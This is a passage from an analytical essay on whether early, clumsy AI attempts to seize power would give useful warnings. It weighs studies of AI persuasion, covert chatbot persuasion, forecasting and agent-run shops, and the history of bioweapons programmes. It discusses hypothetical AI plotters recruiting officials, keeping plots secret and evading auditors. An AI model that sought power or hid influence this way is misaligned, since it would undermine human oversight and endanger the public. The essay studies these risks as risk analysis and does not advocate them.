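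The far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986 had the most effect in countries where people were already inclined to change. Italy had no reactors of the Soviet design that exploded, but Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and the country had closed all its plants by 1990. France went on relying on nuclear power. At Chernobyl, operators restarted the three surviving reactors, and the last of them ran until 2000. So an accident can end the industry in one country while the reactors most like the one that failed keep running in another. A response this uneven would be a poor result for AI, because a dangerous system could do harm far beyond the country that built it.

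AI is also much more useful than most of the things governments have managed to ban. Kaj Sotala, another commenter on Soares's post, recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. His examples were human cloning, chemical weapons (which work badly in modern warfare) and the refrigerant gases called CFCs (which had good substitutes).

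The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 was much faster. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks later, and regulators soon required stronger cockpit doors. The United States also later invaded Iraq, whose government had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some officials already wanted to topple that government and used the attacks as an excuse. They think politicians could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if enough people in government were ready beforehand.

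These shocks were all accidents or disasters, whereas a clumsy bid for power would be a failed attack. Hijackings are a closer parallel. In December 1994 hijackers seized an Air France jet in Algiers, and French officials came to suspect that they meant to blow it up over Paris or crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Commandos stormed the plane on the ground in Marseille. These hijackers had relied on the airline's own pilots, but some of the hijackers of 2001 had taken flying lessons. Despite seven years' warning, American airlines still had no cockpit doors strong enough to keep them out.

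In August 2006, by contrast, British police stopped a plot to destroy transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives before anyone had boarded a plane. Airports in Britain and the United States restricted liquids the same day. The main difference from 1994 is that by 2006 governments already feared this kind of attack and had agencies that could change the rules quickly. A failed attempt can therefore prompt action, but this one did so only because an earlier disaster had prepared people to respond. An early failure by an AI might come before any such disaster.

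### Who would need to respond

Most of these comparisons are about governments, which may be the wrong audience. Hubinger, commenting on Soares's post, hoped mainly that a warning would change the behaviour of large AI developers that already took the danger seriously. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected a warning to lead to more work on alignment and make it easier to persuade companies to use particular safety techniques. This is the best reply to the claim that an early attempt would change nothing, because a developer's engineers need far less convincing than a parliament. They could read the purchasing agent's records themselves and change how they train the next model without waiting for a blackout or a new law.

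But they work for companies with competitors. If the right response is expensive, such as delaying a product for a year, a company may want its rivals to do the same, and that again involves governments. A reader of lc's post agreed that a large AI disaster would lead to strong regulation, but worried that a small one would not, and that weaker systems were more likely to cause small ones. lc also doubts that there will be a major disaster that serves as a useful warning, because a misaligned AI that could kill millions could probably kill everyone.

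In a quick estimate in the 2022 comments on Soares's post, Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one came, he gave about an 80% chance that people would put more resources into alignment and be more careful, and then about a 70% chance that this would be enough. Multiplied together, these give a less than 6% chance that a warning shot would come and lead to a sufficient response. Another commenter disagreed with the 80% figure and offered to bet against it.

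Eli Lifland assumed that things would go badly without a warning. He thought a warning 75% likely, but gave only a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would turn a bad outcome into a good one. Multiplying these gives about a 0.66% chance that a warning would lead to a good outcome in this way. On his figures, making a warning certain would raise that chance only to about 0.9%, while guaranteeing a good plan would double it to 1.3%.

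## How well AI persuades, forecasts and runs ventures

The size of the current know-how gap affects how soon AI might make a clumsy bid for power and how clumsy that bid would be. Nobody has tested whether AI can take over a country, but researchers have tested several skills an attempt would need, besides choosing experiments, which Jaffe and Sherburn measured. By late 2026, AI was better than human experts at persuading strangers in writing and about level with them at forecasting, but it was still bad at running a real shop.

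### Persuading strangers in writing

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy proposal out of 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

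The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The "selected" members of the public were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm, and a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

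| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control group | Extra points the AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed.

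The AI did not need a canvasser's feel for people if it could fit about 37 checkable claims into a conversation, much as the robot could ride a bicycle by a method no human could use. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts did no better than the others. Even when slowed down, the AI matched coached champions, so in this narrow setting there is no know-how gap left to close.

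When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters a lot if an AI needs an ally to stay loyal for a year, though hardly at all if it needs to sway a legislator who is voting tomorrow.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's result is impressive, but giving up a few pence is too small a sacrifice to settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion.

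AI models have also outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 participants, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. These results don't show how AI would do against an experienced politician or negotiator, or against someone the listener already trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such people might do better than the experts in their study.

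### Influence that has to stay hidden

In all these experiments, someone had arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI has to wait for an opening and avoid suspicion. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

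Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift was not statistically significant, but the effect of covert persuasion across the full set of questions was.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. That was after Velez and colleagues had added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics because exposure was so low in the first five weeks. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Even adjusted for people who never received the argument, the covert effect was only about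 a fifth as large as the open one.

Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. An AI trying to shift a whole country's opinion in secret would therefore face a trade-off, because longer and more frequent arguments would work better but be easier to spot. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors could catch such an effort by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change politically.

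The experiment tested a restrained instruction on one topic, and training a model to persuade could make it more effective. The more important limit for power-seeking is that the attempt to persuade was hidden, whereas a political adviser can argue openly and hide only the reason for doing so. Suppose the prime minister's aide asks an AI which legislators to approach before a confidence vote. The conversation is already about politics, and the aide wants a long answer full of claims. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, but people in a political office talk about little else. The experiment is good news about secret mass persuasion, but much weaker evidence about persuading the few people whose decisions would matter most in a struggle for power.

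### Forecasting what people will do

An AI planning such a struggle would also have to predict how people will behave. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. There was no real evidence that it was less accurate than the superforecasters (p = 0.41).

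However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a human score that stays fixed. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is fair, and the institute also warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

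Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price for these. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters hadn't either. A system can therefore score well on these questions by relying mostly on the market price, which an AI plotting in secret would not have for its own plot.

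A live contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets ten of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so adding more AI forecasters does not help if most of them are weak.

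Some sceptics have changed their minds, including the forecaster Robert de Neufville. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close to doing so. At the time, AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the change in the Metaculus contest also supports his view.

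Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction, about forecasting, has held so far, since AI has not clearly beaten trained people. But AI has nearly caught up in little more than a year, and we cannot tell from these results whether it will stop there. The tests also cover more than geopolitics. ForecastBench, for example, includes questions about share prices and Wikipedia statistics as well as armed conflict, so an AI that matches people's overall score may not match them at predicting coups.

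Conditional forecasts are harder than ordinary ones and matter more for gaining power. An ordinary forecast estimates whether a party will win the next election, while a conditional one estimates how its victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander agrees that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Almost everything a plotter wants to know is conditional, such as whether a colonel would join the plot or tell the president if offered a ministry. The plotter can't find that answer in the news and can make the offer only once.

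### Running a shop

Running a shop lets AI agents act on their predictions over many weeks, while dealing with suppliers and customers who have their own interests. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has tried this in a simulation and with real businesses.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers and bargain with them by email, and some try to cheat it. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the rankings with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. The strongest models bargained persistently or found better suppliers, and they worked as steadily at the end of the year as at the start. The rankings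 only compare models with each other, so they don't show how a human shopkeeper would have done.

The real businesses went worse. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, a $21,000 budget to open a café in Stockholm with human baristas. As described in Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. But by mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit into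 the text it could consider at once.

A different agent, Luna, had a similar problem while managing a shop in San Francisco that summer. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local news report that the shop had no customers and nothing useful to buy, and was losing money fast.

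PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes another agent, which ran a vending operation in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

Forgetting an order for gloves has little to do with tacit knowledge, and better note-taking might fix it. The newsroom failure is closer to what we would expect if AI lacked practical know-how. Any experienced shopkeeper would have known that the journalists were trying to trick her, even if she could not list the signs. The persuasion experiments measured how much an AI can sway people but not how well it resists manipulation, and anyone seeking power among ambitious rivals needs both skills.

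It is hard to tell how many of these problems newer models have fixed. Andon Labs used lessons from its real vending machines to make the simulation messier, adding the dishonest suppliers, and to give models better tools for taking notes. Newer models earn more in it, but a simulated supplier is probably easier to handle than a group of journalists with time to spare. The café and the two shops were also different businesses, so comparing them does not show whether a newer model would have avoided an older one's mistakes. At best, the simulation shows that models can learn to bargain with difficult suppliers, which the real shops suggest is not yet enough to make a business work.

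### Getting every step right

One silly mistake can ruin a long plan, even if the AI has all the skills it needs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often leading models make such mistakes on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They based the questions on ones that at least one model had already got wrong.

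The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. An AI that worked by email would avoid many of these errors, but one that relied on camera footage to track guards might not.

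These were single questions, and small error rates add up over a longer task. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If the AI gets each step right 98% of the time, the plan works about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it works about 95% of the time. An improvement that barely shows on a short test can therefore turn a plan that usually fails into one that nearly always succeeds.

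That calculation leaves out recovery. If the AI notices and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes before they do any damage, the chance of success becomes

(1 − 0.02 × (1 − *c*))⁵⁰

An AI that fixes nine out of ten mistakes succeeds about 90% of the time, and one that fixes 19 out of 20 succeeds as often as an AI that gets 99.9% of its steps right the first time. A full year in the vending simulation takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If one message in 50 were a fatal mistake, almost no run would reach the end, so the models must be recovering from many of their errors.

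Mistakes in political plans are probably harder to undo than mistakes in running a vending machine. A shop can return stock it ordered by mistake, but a plotter who invites the wrong general to join a coup cannot take the invitation back. Mistakes are also not really independent. An AI that repeatedly misreads one kind of situation will succeed more than 36% of the time on plans that avoid such situations, and much less often on plans that depend on them.

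### Knowing what it does not know

An AI that knew it was unreliable might wait, so its ability to judge its own limits affects whether it makes an early attempt to gain power. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures a simple form of this ability with AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), most tests encourage guessing because they penalise a wrong answer no more than a blank one, whereas AA-Omniscience penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know.

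In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra was only modestly more accurate, so a model can evidently guess much less without knowing many more facts. A low rate therefore does not prove that a model knows much. The lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in early September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

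Models that guess half the time when they don't know the answer could plausibly be the kind of rash system titotal describes, which acts years too soon. The wide differences between models also support his argument, since only one system has to be rash. But companies have good commercial reasons to reduce guessing, because customers dislike confident wrong answers, and if they succeed, they may also make premature bids for power less likely.

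Factual questions are only a rough guide to this, however, because knowing that you can't name a country's interior minister is different from knowing whether he would arrest you. The forecasting results suggest that AI can put sensible probabilities on uncertain events when somebody asks it to and gives it the right tools, but it might still fail to do this for its own plans, as people often do.

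### Political skills that nobody has measured

No study has measured how well AI builds a coalition, keeps a plot secret or chooses when to act among real people with power at stake. Negotiation games such as Diplomacy test some of these skills, but the players know the rules and can start again after a defeat.

Building a coalition takes more than persuading several people one at a time. In the experiments, each persuader talked to one stranger for about 15 minutes. A plotter may need the support of six people who distrust one another, some of whom will join only if they think the others already have. The plotter may also lose one person's support by making a promise to win over another.

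The covert chatbot only had to avoid revealing its own instructions, whereas keeping a plot secret means controlling what other people say for months, including a colonel's wife or a driver who notices that three generals keep visiting the same farmhouse.

The nearest evidence on how well AI can choose when to act comes from forecasting tests, but those tests fix the date in advance. A forecaster might have to predict, for example, whether something will happen by the end of the month. Rivals trying to oust a prime minister, by contrast, have to decide whether to call the vote on Tuesday, when they are two votes short, or wait until Thursday, when they might have the numbers but she might have heard about the plan.

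## What past bioweapons programmes show about missing know-how

Nobody can safely test how an AI would do in a real struggle for power. The nearest historical parallel is probably the attempt to build biological weapons, which is also dangerous, usually secret and hard to learn from documents. Several governments and one religious group spent years on it, and most achieved much less than one would expect given their money and staff.

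### Why written instructions were not enough

Two researchers who have studied past bioweapons programmes dispute the claim, made by American intelligence officials since at least the 1980s, that anyone with the right materials, equipment and scientific papers could make a biological weapon. Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, looked at a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan and concluded that a useful weapon was "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". It also took skills that the plant's scientists had built up over years of work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article she later expanded into a book, argues that even the right expertise is not enough if a programme is badly organised and managed. Secrecy makes it harder both to build up the necessary skills and to run a programme well.

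Even excellent scientists needed years to learn weapons work. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vector, a Soviet laboratory that recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. They took about five years to learn the work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another site were training them. Veterans of the American programme, who had started without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. The two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it fits what Collins found about laser builders who had contact with a successful laboratory.

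No one scientist could pass on a whole programme, because each knew only part of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls what a team knows together "communal knowledge". Philip Egert's review of her book in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, repeats her example of a controversial influenza experiment. The team spent ten years preparing and four more doing the research, then described it in an eight-page article. Much of what the article left out was probably what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, spread across many people who could each have explained their own part. An AI that assisted every member of such a team might be able to put the parts together.

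Some of the knowledge also depended on the place. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea about a Belgian researcher who spent a year at a New York laboratory learning one routine procedure. He could do it by the end of the year, but not after he returned to Belgium, perhaps because the water was slightly different.

Experts may forget how much practical know-how they use. An interviewer asked former weapons scientists whether a terrorist group could do what they had done, and they first said it would be easy. When she had them go through the work stage by stage, they thought of something else the group would have to know at each stage, and they ended up less sure. An AI that learned from what experts write might absorb only their first answer. People have made a similar mistake. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons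 because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make.

### How long the Soviet programme took

The Soviet Union's troubles show how much time and effort know-how can require, even for a rich and determined government with thousands of staff and a working process. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military institute in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The military then cut back its work there. According to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, the military moved key specialists and equipment to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, between 1984 and 1987, and the plant had developed its anthrax weapon by 1988.

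On these dates, the result came roughly four years after the move began and nine years after the accident. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley dates it earlier, writing in the roundtable that the plant completed the production process in the early 1980s. That would make the delay shorter, though probably still years long. Either way, the government was transferring its own work to its own plant with help from its own experts, and it eventually succeeded.

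The programme as a whole was slow too. It started about 20 years before the American one, but by the 1960s it had achieved only about as much. It grew enormously in its last 20 years but never produced a weapon from a genetically engineered agent, one of its main aims. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the way the state ran it. Officials kept laboratories apart to keep the programme secret, so scientists often did not know who had already solved their problem. The KGB and the Communist Party interfered in the research, and staff sometimes faked results.

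The reviewers in Eden and colleagues' roundtable admire this account but find gaps in it. Jacques Hymans asks how such a badly organised programme accomplished anything, and Alexander Montgomery thinks it is a poor test of what a more capable programme could do with genetic engineering. She replies that some directors worked around the system, but their successes rarely spread to other sites.

Hymans also complains that she does not say clearly enough what counts as success. He writes that if the wind had been blowing towards the centre of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the accident might have killed tens of thousands of people, years before the Soviets had what she calls a weapon. She answers that an agent is not a weapon until someone has tested a way to deliver it. That standard makes sense for an army, which needs to know what its weapons will do, but people who cannot use an agent reliably can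 still cause a disaster with it.

The accident also shows how long the cause of a visible failure can remain in dispute. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but outside scientists disagreed for years. The programme ran for another decade before President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

Some of the Soviet programme's problems would not apply to AI. A developer can copy a trained model to another data centre without losing skill. Secret programmes also tend to promote people for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with party loyalists, and in South Africa a dentist ran one of the weapons facilities. Copies of an AI that shared the same aims might not have to choose between loyalty and competence. But a plot among AI systems would still have to stay secret, and an agent that could not openly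 ask for help would have the same trouble as a Soviet scientist who did not know whom to ask.

### Aum Shinrikyo fails without anyone noticing

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the apocalypse was coming and later that his followers should bring it about. They began seriously pursuing weapons in 1990, after spending millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and winning hardly any votes.

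The most detailed account of what they did is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which came out of a project led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig. The team interviewed former leaders of the group, including some on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarises its findings and adds his own in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

The group had enough money and educated members. One senior member was a doctor, and the head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral research in virology, but he had no practical experience with the kind of organism they chose. Secrecy made the work harder, because the group avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace an order. Bleek thinks the group probably never had anything harmful to release, and that it made so many other mistakes that it would almost certainly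 have failed anyway. It tested its product on mice before its first releases, saw no effect, and went ahead regardless.

| Date | What Aum Shinrikyo did | What the police did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | Sprayed liquid near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace | Nothing, as nobody noticed |
| Autumn 1990 | Dismantled its weapons facilities because it feared a raid | Arrested three leaders for land fraud, unaware that the group was building a weapons plant on the land |
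| 1993 | Sprayed material from the roof of its building in a residential area | Visited after neighbours complained about the smell, and took samples but did not test them |
| June 1994 | Released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people | Suspected a local man whose own wife was badly injured |
| Late 1994 | Had a sarin plant at its main compound | Found chemical traces of sarin nearby |
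| March 1995 | Released sarin on the Tokyo underground | Raided the group's buildings two days later |

*Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) puts the toll of the underground attack at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. No one tested the samples from 1993 until after the attack. If the police had tested them at once, they might have discovered, more than a year before the attack, what the group was attempting.

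These clumsy early attempts gave almost no warning, though such attempts might be expected to. The releases in 1990 hurt nobody, so nobody had a reason to investigate. In 1993 the police had a complaint about a smell but no particular reason to suspect a biological weapon. The Matsumoto attack killed people, but investigators spent months looking at the wrong man. In terms of the timing problem set out earlier, the first attempt came in 1990, the group had a working weapon by 1994, and the response did not come until 1995.

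Aum Shinrikyo never overcame its lack of skill in biology and switched to chemical weapons instead. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that biology takes a "hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists can follow a recipe. So a lack of know-how on one route may only send a determined group down another. An AI that was bad at winning over legislators might similarly turn to hacking, and people could learn little from its years of political failure about when it would gain power.

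Bleek writes that the lack of consequences after its failures emboldened the group. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. The Japanese authorities learned little about the biological programme because they concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had caused casualties. Apparently nobody questioned the key members in detail about their biological work until Danzig's team did.

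Montgomery, in Eden and colleagues' roundtable, wonders whether it might be better to let hostile governments and groups waste their effort on weapons they cannot make, since their attempts would also be an excellent sign of what they intend. This is close to the hope that clumsy AI systems will expose themselves. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects Montgomery's suggestion. American intelligence has a poor record of judging these programmes, she says, and leaving people alone gives them the stable conditions they need to learn. She adds that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". The history of Aum Shinrikyo supports her, because its attempts would have revealed its intentions only to someone who was already looking for them and was willing to test a sample.

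### Has the barrier fallen?

Most of this happened before 2000, and biologists work differently now. They can buy kits for many procedures, pay companies to do others, and automate some of the repetitive work. Scholars call this deskilling, because work that once took a specialist may come to need less skill. Revill and Jefferson argue that communications technology has also partly eroded tacit knowledge. In her introduction to the roundtable, Lynn Eden asks whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument will still hold given new gene-editing methods.

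Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks new tools help less than people expect, because they create problems of their own that only an experienced user can diagnose. One of her students studied a standard machine for copying DNA and found that it automated only one step. In her interview with Hear This Idea, she also cites Libya, which bought uranium enrichment equipment on the black market. Inspectors later found it still in its crates, because nobody in Libya knew how to use it.

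Her evidence on kits is less one-sided than she suggests. She describes scientists going online to ask why a kit has failed and getting answers from colleagues, though a fix that works in one laboratory often fails in another. These exchanges also put tacit knowledge into writing. Although each answer may be unreliable, thousands of them together could still be a useful guide, especially to an AI system that has read them all.

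How much a new tool matters also depends on how many stages it helps with. If a project has five stages and a group has an even chance of getting through each one, the group will succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A kit that makes one stage certain raises that to about 6%, whereas advice that raises the chance of success at every stage to 80% raises it to about 33%. Most kits help with a single stage, but an AI assistant could help with all of them, which is why researchers have begun running trials of AI help in laboratories.

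Know-how can also be lost. *Bioweapons proliferation*, an article on the Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, examines how quickly the tacit knowledge of its scientists would fade once they stopped work. The United States lost some of its know-how when nuclear specialists retired after the Cold War. In the early 2000s the government had trouble making a material for Trident missile warheads that it had made before. A saved copy of an AI model does not lose skills in this way, so people could not count on an AI forgetting a skill once it had learned it.

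### A few failures are weak evidence

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book gives the time and money that went into five programmes.

| Programme | Time and money | Result | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | Several working weapons, none from engineered agents | The collapse of the Soviet Union |
| United States | 27 years, $700 million | A small arsenal that disappointed the military | President Nixon's decision in 1969 |
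| Iraq | 20 years, with over $80 million in the last five | No effective weapon | The 1991 Gulf War and UN inspections |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations | The end of apartheid |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Six years, about $10 million | No working biological weapon | The arrests of 1995 |

The two programmes with the most time and money eventually produced weapons, so missing know-how delayed them and raised their costs. In the other three, it seems more to have stopped people, but something else ended each programme before anyone could see whether more time would have been enough. South Africa's programme may not even count as a failure. Hymans points out that the government had mainly asked for assassination weapons, and that death squads used them extensively.

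Even if all three programmes count as failures, three is a very small sample. If each had an even chance of success, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of all three failing. They also shared faults, such as secrecy and a shortage of relevant expertise, so they provide less evidence than three independent tests would. The podcast's host raised with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley the worry that the next group might have a better manager. She answered that secrecy would push even competent people to appoint colleagues they trusted over those who knew the work.

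The American programme gives her some support because it drew on scientists from Harvard and MIT and was still slow. But it also had a low priority and no unified management, so it was not well organised. The Manhattan Project was secret too, and it produced a nuclear bomb within about three years. In the roundtable, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes part of its stability to General Leslie Groves, who kept politicians informed and the project funded, while Montgomery praises Robert Oppenheimer for keeping bureaucracy to a minimum in the laboratory. Nuclear weapons pose different problems, but a secret project can evidently succeed if the people running it are good enough.

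In the years after the Tokyo attack, several senior American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with biological, chemical or similar weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back at these forecasts about a quarter of a century later, when no attack on that scale had taken place. This is some evidence that the know-how barrier is real, but it is also partly evidence that few people try, perhaps because, as Egert suggests, explosives are quicker and more certain. Bleek knows of only two attempts by non-state attackers to make and spread a biological weapon through the air, or to use anthrax.

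The other case, besides Aum Shinrikyo's, was the series of anthrax letters that someone posted to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, but he died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, Ivins already had the know-how he needed, because he had acquired it legitimately over years in his job. An AI could also acquire know-how legitimately, through the work it is deployed to do.

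## Whether AI supplies missing laboratory skill, and what that says about power

AI would lower the know-how barrier to biological weapons if it could give untrained people laboratory skill without years of practice. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with AI help than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Most early studies measured uplift with written questions or plans, but a few teams have since watched novices work in real laboratories.

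### Eight weeks at the bench

The research non-profit Active Site ran the largest of these trials between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

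The tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and nobody showed them how to use the equipment. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The *P* value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

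Active Site's own summary gives the completion rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells was closest to significance (*P* = 0.059), and people with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant.

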